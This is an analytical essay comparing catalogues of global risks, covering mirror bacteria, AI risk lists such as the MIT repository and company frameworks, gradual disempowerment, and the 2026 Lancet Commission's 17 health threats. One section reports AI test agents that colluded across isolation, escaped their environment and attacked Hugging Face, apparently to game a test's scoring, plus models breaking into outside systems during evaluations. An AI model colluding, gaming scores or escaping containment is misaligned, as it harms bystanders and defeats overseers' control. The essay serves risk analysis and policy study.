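All six catalogues did have an entry for engineered pathogens. A man-made microbe that killed people around the world would fit that description. Relman called the possible result "a pandemic of unprecedented scale" in a lecture reported in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics also covers unidentified routes, so it may have included mirror bacteria before anyone had studied them.

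The broad entry is much less useful for judging severity. Thorstad's objection that a pathogen would have to reach almost every community is a serious one for a virus that spreads from person to person, because isolated groups can avoid it and it dies out when it runs out of hosts. But a mirror bacterium might live in soil, water and many other species, so a remote island could be exposed to it repeatedly. It might also destroy crops. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, regard this combination of harm to people, animals, plants and ecosystems as unlike any biological threat studied before.

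The "engineered pandemics" entry would not have suggested the right precautions either. A government worried by it might restrict work on dangerous viruses and stockpile vaccines, but a mirror bacterium need not resemble any microbe that causes disease today. Short of the organism itself, Adamala and colleagues most want to prevent the production of complete sets of mirror genes or proteins, and the entry would not have led anyone to control those. If the entry counts as covering mirror bacteria, they were an unnoticed mechanism of a known hazard, as nuclear winter was for nuclear war. Otherwise, the catalogues omitted a hazard.

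### The severity argument, link by link

The case for catastrophe has five links, and each has some support from experiment or observation.

| Link | Evidence so far | What people infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Chemists have made long strands of mirror DNA and large, working mirror proteins | Somebody could build a whole mirror cell within 10 to 30 years |
| Growth | Common bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness | A mirror version would find enough of these nutrients outside the laboratory |
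| Immune evasion | Mirror proteins resist processing by immune cells and often fail to trigger antibodies | Immune systems would largely fail against a whole mirror cell, and infections could kill |
| Spread | Viruses and many other enemies of bacteria depend on handed molecules | Escape from these enemies would make up for scarcer food |
| Countermeasures | Most antibiotics depend on handed molecules, and even secure laboratories have accidents | Nobody could protect enough people, animals and crops after a release |

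The evidence that mirror bacteria could be built comes only from work on their parts. Biologists have not yet built a self-replicating cell from non-living parts even with ordinary molecules, as BBC Science Focus points out. Marshall reports that estimates of the time needed range from 10 to 50 years. Cuéllar and colleagues write that spending $500 million to $1 billion might shorten it. All these figures are extrapolations, and a single unexpected obstacle could make them far too low.

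The claim that mirror bacteria could grow has the firmest basis. The laws of chemistry are the same for both forms, so a mirror bacterium fed on symmetrical nutrients must grow as fast as the original. It is less certain how much of this food it would find inside a body. Szostak expects the concentrations to be low and growth perhaps slow, but slow growth could still be dangerous if nothing kills the cells. A bacterium that divided once a day would have 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, descendants after 40 days if none died and the food lasted.

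The experiments on immunity used isolated mirror molecules, and a whole cell might give the immune system more to recognise. No one has exposed an animal to a mirror bacterium, since none exists. Some scientists point out that certain sugars on the surface of disease-causing microbes already occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak through the skin and gut and do little damage because the immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues infer from this that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections, which is reasonable but depends on how badly the immune response would fail.

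Szostak told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist the normal viruses that infect bacteria. Adamala and colleagues are less certain about other barriers to the spread of mirror bacteria. They think the bacteria would probably evade many other predators, but write only that they "may be" resistant to most antibiotics that competing microbes produce.

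Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", as he told Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The dispute comes down to two rates. If g is the daily rate at which a population grows by division and d the rate at which its members die, its net growth is

r = g − d

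Suppose ordinary soil bacteria grow and die at the same rate, 0.5 per day, so their numbers are steady. A mirror bacterium with less food might grow at only 0.2, but if few predators could eat it and its death rate were 0.1, its numbers would rise by about 10 percent a day. With a growth rate of 0.05 and the same death rate, it would disappear. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Inside a body there may also be few competitors, so a bacterium could do badly in soil and still be dangerous to a patient.

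Whether countermeasures could stop mirror bacteria depends more on logistics than on biology. A few existing antibiotics should work on them, and chemists could design others. But in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization considers treatment for people extremely difficult to develop and distribute, and treatment for all affected species and the environment probably impossible. Mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria could reduce the bacteria's numbers, but they have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm, according to the technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief.

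### What the links add up to

Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not claim that a mirror bacterium would end humanity. IFLScience reported that one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

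An example with invented numbers shows what follows from that uncertainty. Suppose somebody has built a mirror bacterium and released it. A worried biologist might give growth, immune evasion and spread a 50 percent chance each, and the failure of countermeasures 80 percent:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1

A sceptic who gave the first three links 10 percent each would get 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. The two estimates differ by a factor of 125. Both may be too low, because immune evasion and escape from predators are not independent. Each depends on the idea that a reversed molecule does not fit.

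The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to build the organism. Few people see large benefits in building it, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and a 1 in 1,250 chance of global catastrophe is a great deal to risk for scientific curiosity. The difference matters very much for a catalogue of risks, whose compiler would also have to estimate the chance that somebody builds and releases a mirror bacterium. That chance depends on laws that do not exist yet.

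### The doubters and the replies

Some scientists think the warning came too early. Markus Schmidt, who works on biosafety in Vienna, told Marshall that biologists are "very, very far away" from a mirror bacterium and have more pressing problems. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, agrees that one is far out of reach and opposes a broad moratorium that might hold up medical research. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, answers that scientists usually raise such concerns only when careers and large sums of money already depend on a technology. Her argument for warning early is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the threat is real.

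Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University suggests that mirror bacteria might die outside the laboratory, because synthetic organisms tend to be fragile. Szostak concedes that the first mirror bacterium would probably be "quite crippled", but expects that a team able to build it could also make it hardier. Schmidt proposes several layers of protection, such as making the cells depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. Adamala and colleagues reply that later engineers could remove such safeguards quite easily. Schmidt's proposal deals only with accidents, not deliberate misuse. Vogel doubts that misuse would succeed, because even well-equipped states have struggled to make biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

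The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which summarises a two-day workshop held in Washington in September 2025, is the fullest record of the doubts. Co-chair Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. He and his co-chair, Harshini Mukundan, stressed how much remains uncertain. Karl Thompson, a member of the planning committee, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Participants also raised survivorship bias. What biologists know about how bacteria live in soil and in hosts comes from species that succeeded, but most new kinds of organism may fail and leave no trace.

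The participants listed many unanswered questions, including how quickly an immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could compete for nutrients, and which predators could eat them. The severity argument depends heavily on the answers. Even so, Ellington, who has said that mirror life would be about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, suggested at the workshop that researchers should perhaps not make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would set the same limit. Zhu would not, because mirror ribosomes could also make medicines.

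Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told the workshop about a hazard that was added to an official list and later removed. In 2016 the American government's annual threat assessment included gene editing among weapons of mass destruction. In later editions the government called it a technology to watch, and eventually dropped it. The same could happen with mirror bacteria, but gene editing already existed in 2016, so people could learn from experience what it could do, whereas experience with a mirror bacterium might come too late to be useful.

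Esvelt says that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the central argument, and that the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would do the most harm. He overstates the case, given the questions about immunity and survival. Researchers could answer some of these questions without building any organism, for example by exposing animals or cultured tissue to harmless mirror molecules. The argument remains unrefuted partly because they have not yet done such experiments.

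Both sides have interests at stake. Strict rules could limit the work of laboratories like Zhu's. Members of the group behind the warning co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that addresses the risk and that paid for the Academies' workshop. The National Academies did not endorse the views participants expressed there. But several of the scientists who gave the warning had once pursued the goal they were arguing against. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its main findings.

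### Official positions

In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two scientists who co-wrote the *Science* article wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Major funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have since said they will not fund such work.

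In a position published on February 5, 2026, WHO said that catastrophic harm to people, animals, plants and the environment was plausible, that it saw few benefits, and that the technology was at least a decade away. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce it. She had also learned from the debate on gene editing that a moratorium without criteria for ending it amounts to a ban. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, described the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

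The American research organisation RAND published two works on mirror life on July 31, 2026. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators cannot wait and adjust their rules as they learn, because containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States work with China on joint restraint and promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Its companion, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), notes that governments have not yet set out policies of their own. The Biological Weapons Convention is broad enough to forbid a mirror weapon, according to Lentzos, but it has little means of enforcement.

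These statements show that official concern has spread quickly, but they add less evidence than their number suggests because they are closer to endorsements of one argument than to separate assessments. WHO relies heavily on the 2024 analysis, and Kalra and colleagues start from the experts' assessment. British government advisers did add a point of their own, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language press report. They noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

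The discussion continued at a conference in Singapore on September 28, 2026. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had recommended research on detection in case prevention fails. A working test could reveal a release sooner, but doctors and farmers would still need a way to stop the bacteria.

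## Lists of AI risks and the incidents of 2026

Artificial intelligence appears in all six scholarly catalogues compared earlier, usually as a single entry. Researchers, companies and governments now publish separate lists of AI risks, and these lists are still growing. In July 2026 AI agents attacked another company's computers during a test, so the lists can be compared with a real event.

### How the MIT repository merges other lists

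The largest of these lists, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), combines others. The March 2026 version of this Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team searched for documents that classify AI risks in general and found 17,288 records. Software ranked them by likely relevance, and the team screened 7,945 before judging that further reading would find little. That search, along with references and expert suggestions, produced 43 documents. Experts later suggested another 31 that qualified.

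The team copied out every category and subcategory of risk and sorted the entries in two ways. The first scheme classifies causes by whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system's release. The second divides the harms into 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to weapons and loss of human control. The team made each scheme by revising an existing classification until it fitted the entries. It discarded 87 entries that did not describe a risk, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation".

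The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had about 770 entries, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The total has more than doubled since then, but the individual lists it draws on are no more complete. On average, each list covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, or a third, with a range of 1 to 20. In 2024 the average was 34 percent of the 23 subdomains the repository had then.

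### What the overlap can show

The one-third figure measures how much authors agree about what to include. It does not mean that a typical author overlooked two-thirds of the danger, because many authors wrote about a narrow subject and had no reason to discuss risks outside it. Thirteen documents concern only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and four concern only artificial general intelligence.

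Merging the lists corrects for such differences in scope, but it can still miss subjects that few authors think of. Suppose each author independently has a chance q of mentioning a certain risk. The chance that all 74 leave it out is

(1 − q)⁷⁴

If q is 10 percent, the chance that the merged list lacks the risk is about 1 in 2,400. If q is 3 percent, the share of documents that discuss the welfare of AI systems, the chance is about 10 percent, and if q is 1 percent, it is 48 percent. The real chance is higher because authors read each other's work and so are not independent. If no author has thought of a risk, q is zero and the merged list will lack it, however many documents the team adds.

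The repository also gives no likelihood or severity for its entries. They range from plagiarism to pandemics, and counting them doesn't show which matter most. The MIT survey of 272 experts described above gives estimates only for broad kinds of risk.

### Four lists for advanced AI

Companies and regulators need shorter lists because they have to test for every risk on them. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to comply with EU law. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

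OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, set out the risks each company watches for in its own models. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments. Its second edition appeared in February 2026.

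| Risk | EU code | OpenAI | Anthropic | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | tested, no formal threshold | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | under research | as sabotage by a model | yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | as a source of other risks | yes | yes | no separate entry |
| Manipulation of beliefs | yes | removed in 2025 | no | yes |
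| Effects on jobs and human autonomy | left to the developer | no | no | yes |

The lists agree most closely on weapons and cyberattacks, where testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. They differ more on manipulation and slow social change, which are harder to measure.

OpenAI's risk framework now covers only dangers that can be measured. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must also be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far below the scale of a global catastrophe.

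Under these rules OpenAI removed persuasion, which its 2023 list had included. It now deals with persuasion through rules for how its products behave and limits on political campaigning, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "research categories", for dangers that could be severe but do not yet meet the conditions. The group also includes models that deliberately perform badly in tests, copy themselves, or undermine safeguards.

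None of this means persuasion had become less dangerous. Developers that follow the European code still have to assess persuasion, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. The International AI Safety Report also shortened its list of risks because its scope changed. The first edition, in January 2025, listed 13, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI and listed eight. It dropped those four subjects and added human autonomy.

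Some changes only move the boundaries between entries. OpenAI's guidelines for its models once distinguished misaligned goals from execution errors. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that a new version combines the two as failures that originate with the model, and distinguishes harmful instructions given by users from those given by outsiders. Thezvi would have kept the old distinction as well. That distinction matters for prevention because a better-tested model may make fewer errors and still pursue the wrong goal.

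### Where an unlisted risk would go

Of the four, the European code has the most explicit procedure for risks not on its list. Besides the four fixed entries, developers must draw up their own list of risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests examples, including major accidents and concentration of power. Developers must also consider past accidents and near misses, and run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. For each risk they find, they write scenarios and estimate its probability and severity.

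This procedure is more useful than a residual category, which assigns a number to unlisted risks but gives nobody a reason to look for them. However, as Georgetown University's CSET describes the process, a developer repeats it until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks", so a risk that the search misses cannot delay a release.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also complained that staff at the EU's AI Office were capable but faced constant deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and think about what they meant. They proposed a foresight unit to do this.

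OpenAI uses its research categories for known dangers that researchers are still working out how to measure, so the categories can't include dangers that no one has identified.

### Gradual disempowerment

The risk of gradual disempowerment fits badly into most of these procedures. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover or any AI system trying to seize power.

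They argue that institutions serve people now because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That dependence gives people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI does more of the work more cheaply, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. People could still vote or refuse to buy, but wealth shapes politics and culture, so losing economic influence makes political and cultural influence harder to defend. Competition keeps the process going, because a company or country that insists on human decisions falls behind those that don't.

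The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow loss of human influence in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, and the MIT repository had a subdomain for lost human agency in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues added a mechanism that linked the economy, culture and the state. Compilers quickly took up the idea. By December 2025 the repository included a framework with separate entries for sudden and gradual loss of control, and Grey and Segerie had placed political and economic disempowerment among the risks that arise from society as a whole.

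Gradual disempowerment remains hard to place on a developer's list. The European code defines loss of control as people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. Under gradual disempowerment, people might be able to shut down any single model but not the economy that depends on all of them. A developer could add the risk under "society as a whole", but it would be assessing only its own model, which might contribute only a little. OpenAI's rule is another obstacle, because the loss could be irreversible but there is no agreed way to measure it in a model.

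The evidence for severity is also incomplete. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path into a transfer of authority to AI, an erosion of human influence, the loss of any realistic way to restore that influence, and a permanent result. The first step has begun in some workplaces, but this does not show that the later ones will follow, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace a system. Citizens could also use AI to understand and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the institutions best placed to reverse the change would by then have the least reason to do so. This is a serious argument about incentives, but it does not include a probability.

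### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A few days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were probably behind the attack, which happened during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

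METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to find out how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

The table compares this with lists that existed beforehand.

| Feature of the incident | Earlier lists |
|---|---|
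| Ability to break into real computer systems | All four lists mention cyberattacks or their developers test for them |
| Attention to the score instead of the intended task | The MIT repository includes "reward hacking", and engineers had studied it for about a decade |
| Escape from a restricted environment | OpenAI had "undermining safeguards" under research, and the EU code names evasion of human oversight as a source of risk |
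| Cooperation among many agents | 7 percent of the documents in the MIT repository cover risks from several AI systems together, and the EU code names collusion as a source of risk |
| Harm to an outside company during a test | 13 percent of the risks that the MIT team classified by cause arise before release, compared with 62 percent after it |

Each feature had therefore appeared somewhere, but none of the four shorter lists had an entry for the combination, in which a test meant to measure a danger started an attack on a bystander. A category such as "malicious use", which a Lancet Commission included in 2026, would not cover it either, because no person intended the attack.

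The agents' cooperation matters most for severity. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. If they really are isolated, the expected number outside is

1,200 × 0.0001 = 0.12

If one agent's discovery reaches all the others and they all use it, the chance of at least one discovery is still 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11.3 percent, but the expected number of agents outside grows more than a thousandfold, to 0.113 × 1,200, or roughly 136. These numbers are invented, but treating the agents as independent is the same mistake as in the fault tree with two diesel generators.

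Press reports still tended to blame a single AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described "an OpenAI model" that "went rogue". Most published lists also consider AI one system at a time. The MIT team added its subdomain for multiple agents only in 2025.

Another weakness is that the European code requires a full assessment only before a release and after certain later changes. The code applies throughout a model's life, including development, and calls for lighter tests along the way, but OpenAI's agents did their damage before a full assessment was required. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

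After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations going back to April, affecting three organisations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. These incidents were early signs of the danger, but nobody had yet recognised the pattern, as with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident.

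Finding matches after the event is easy when a list has 1,725 entries. A harder test is whether the entries led anyone to take the right precautions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, had noted that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI had therefore connected cyber risk and misalignment on paper. But Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were too weak.

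OpenAI then paused some work, isolated its test environments more strictly and introduced monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. In August it was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023. The main failure was therefore in containment and monitoring, and the gaps in the lists were a smaller part of the problem. The incident is evidence about how an AI accident can begin and spread, but because it killed nobody, it is weak evidence about the chance that one ends in a global catastrophe.

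### A laboratory trial and the models that followed

Severity estimates can go out of date even when the list of risks is right. All four lists include biological weapons, and a central question is whether AI helps untrained people do the necessary laboratory work. An AI's good answers to written questions do not settle this, because a novice also needs practical skill.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. From June to August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks related to those needed to produce a virus. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

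Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

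The trial was better evidence than an opinion survey, and it counts against claims that the chatbots of 2025 could turn beginners into virologists. But it does not rule out that they helped. Because so few people finished, the margin of error on the difference in completion rates is about 7.5 percentage points either way. If AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably not have detected it.

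The results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. In June, Anthropic described the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

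The two findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using older models, whereas Anthropic was describing capable groups using a newer one. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, without random assignment or a laboratory comparison group. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October. Anyone compiling a list of risks who needs a severity estimate therefore has to choose between strong evidence about old models and weaker evidence about current ones.

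The change was even faster in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" in cyber ability, meaning that it might make existing kinds of serious attack easier. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level for new kinds of threat. It confirmed the rating on September 1, about seven months after the first "High".

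The European code requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the risks have changed. It also calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements after a test. The right size for that margin is hard to estimate because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### The case against longer lists

Sceptics raise a different objection, that these lists can grow without any increase in the danger. Adding an entry takes almost no effort, while removing one requires showing that something will not happen. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take existential risk from AI seriously, concede that many scenarios depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise.

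Some entries are very speculative. Grey and Segerie's chapter covers cyberattacks, but it also includes "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for purpose in life, in which people are safe and prosperous but have nothing meaningful left to do. Another passage describes future civilisations that create trillions of suffering artificial minds. Grey and Segerie mark both passages as optional and admit that scenarios like the second may seem like science fiction.

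The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They warn that measures designed for speculative dangers can cause harm themselves. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might prevent misuse but would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer measures that help against many kinds of accident, such as better defences for computer systems.

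Their advice about defences holds up well after the July 2026 incident, because stronger isolation would have helped whatever the agents' purpose was. The incident also shows the danger of removing entries too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI kept "undermining safeguards" off its main list because it did not yet meet the conditions, and only a few lists covered cooperation between agents. Both occurred together in July 2026. But one successful entry does not justify the others, just as someone who predicted a hundred different accidents would deserve little credit for getting one right.

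Compilers could state what kind of evidence supports each entry, so that speculative risks stay on the list without having the same standing as the rest. Some dangers have already occurred, and these now include agents cooperating to break out of a test. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Other dangers have appeared only in tests, and a third group, which still includes permanent disempowerment, is supported only by argument.

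## The Lancet Commission of 2026 and other lists made by screening

People who compile lists of AI risks add entries more readily than they remove them. Compilers who use screening instead gather many candidates and keep only those that pass fixed rules. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, screened threats this way for more than three years. The commissioners presented 17 threats, chosen from hundreds, at the World Health Summit in Berlin on October 11, 2026.

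### From hundreds of candidates to 17

*The Lancet* announced the Commission in December 2022, with Natalia Kanem, then head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, as chairs. IHME (2022) named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and antibiotic resistance among the early topics. Down To Earth's *Lancet's new commission aims to tackle potential public health threats* added women's reproductive rights, food insecurity and weakening cooperation between countries. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026) reports that Murray later told The Guardian the group had first concentrated on conflict, climate and pandemics and then widened its search.

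A threat had to meet three conditions, according to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a Greek press report:

- Size: it could cost at least a billion DALYs by 2100. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life-year, is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.
- Data: the available data were good enough to model it.
- Policy: governments or others had real scope to reduce it.

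*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Kanem put the toll of COVID-19 at roughly 500 million DALYs. A threat therefore had to be at least about twice as harmful as COVID-19 to make the list.

The commissioners thought two of the 17, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction this century. The other 15 are air pollution, resistance to antibiotics, child malnutrition, climate change, conventional war, cuts to health aid, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

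Most of these would not fit in Bostrom's or Ord's catalogue. The commissioners were looking for "the largest causes of future health loss that are amenable to policy action", according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, and these need not be sudden disasters. Obesity, for example, causes deaths worldwide over decades rather than all at once. The original plan also included reproductive rights, food insecurity and weakening cooperation, but these did not become separate entries.

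### What the size rule excludes

The commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100, though they agreed that both could in theory cause extinction. Murray confirmed the exclusion of asteroids in a CSIS podcast, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, saying "We excluded meteors".

A rough calculation supports the decision by the Commission's own standard. The Commission estimated that nuclear conflict would account for 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths, or about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, its threshold of a billion DALYs equals about 14 million expected deaths. The chance of an impact by an asteroid a kilometre or more across is at most about 1 in 50,000 per century. Even if every such impact killed all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected toll would be at most about 164,000, or 1 percent of the threshold. Super-eruptions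 come closer to the threshold. If they occur once every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one in 75 years is about 0.44 percent, so the average super-eruption would have to kill more than three billion people to reach it.

The same arithmetic shows how the rule treats extinction in general. A hazard that would kill everyone needs a probability of at least

14.2 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 580

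to reach 14.2 million expected deaths by 2100. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction would fall short, unless the same hazard also caused enough harm in milder forms. Readers who share Parfit's view of extinction would find that threshold far too high, because DALYs count the years that people lose and give no weight to the generations who would never be born. For a health ministry with a budget to divide, the threshold is easier to defend.

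If a hundred rejected candidates each had a burden of one tenth of the threshold, together they would total 10 billion DALYs, about as much as the Commission's figure for AI. Without an estimate for each rejected candidate, nobody can tell whether their actual total is close to that.

### What the data rule excludes

The commissioners also left out mirror life because they considered it too early to include. This follows from the rule that a hazard must have enough data for a model, since no mirror bacterium exists to measure. The rule will generally exclude new hazards, and it always excludes a catch-all category, so none of the 17 entries covers threats that nobody has named.

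But the commissioners did not apply the rule evenly. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports their admission that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened, so their estimate for AI is theoretical. Where there was no historical data, they used the opinions of experts and forecasters. Forecasters could also give a probability for mirror life, but the tournament that supplied the AI figures took place two years before scientists published their warning about it. AI seems to have met the data rule because somebody had already asked people to estimate its risk.

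The rule also favours what IHME already measures. The institute produces the *Global Burden of Disease*, a large statistical study of what makes people ill and kills them, and the commissioners based their forecasts on it. Smoking, alcohol, high blood pressure and obesity are standard causes in that study, with decades of records from 204 countries and territories. They belong on a list of causes of ill health, but a group that started from other records might have found other threats easy to model.

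The Commission's list of 17 risks has no obvious place for a virus engineered without AI or one released by accident from a laboratory, and none of the rules explains this gap. Its pandemic entry covers only natural pathogens, and its AI entry covers biological weapons made with the help of AI. All six scholarly catalogues have an entry for engineered pathogens.

### The difference between two futures

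For each threat the commissioners modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. They then took the difference in DALYs between 2025 and 2100, which they call the "amenable" loss, as a measure of how much policy could achieve. For events that may never happen they also allowed for likelihood. If p is the probability of the event and L the loss it would cause, the expected amenable loss is

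(p × L in the worst future) − (p × L in the best future)

This measures how much harm people could prevent rather than how dangerous a hazard is. A hazard that would cause 10 billion DALYs whatever anyone did would score zero, and the policy rule would remove it from the list anyway.

The result also depends heavily on which two futures the modellers choose. For climate change, they compared warming of about 1.8 °C with warming of 4.4 °C and found a difference of 1.89 billion DALYs. The higher temperature is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate for its highest emissions scenario, which Ord and others now consider less likely than they once did. If the worst future were 3 °C and harm rose in proportion to warming, the difference would be only about 0.87 billion. It would be smaller still if harm rose faster than that, as it may well do. The estimate also covers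 only direct damage that researchers can measure today, such as deaths from heat and polluted air, and leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). So the climate estimate could be too high or too low.

### What 133 million expected deaths can mean

The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths by 2100. This is an average over futures with and without a nuclear war, so a likely, smaller war and an unlikely, larger one could give the same figure.

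| Chance by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 million | 133 million |
| 47% | 282 million | 133 million |
| 2% | 6.65 billion | 133 million |

The middle row uses the death toll that Xia and colleagues' figures imply for an India-Pakistan war with 100 small weapons, assuming everyone without food dies. The last row assumes a war that kills about four-fifths of humanity. Since the Commission measures a difference, the 2 percent could also be a reduction in risk, for example from 3 percent in the worst future to 1 percent in the best.

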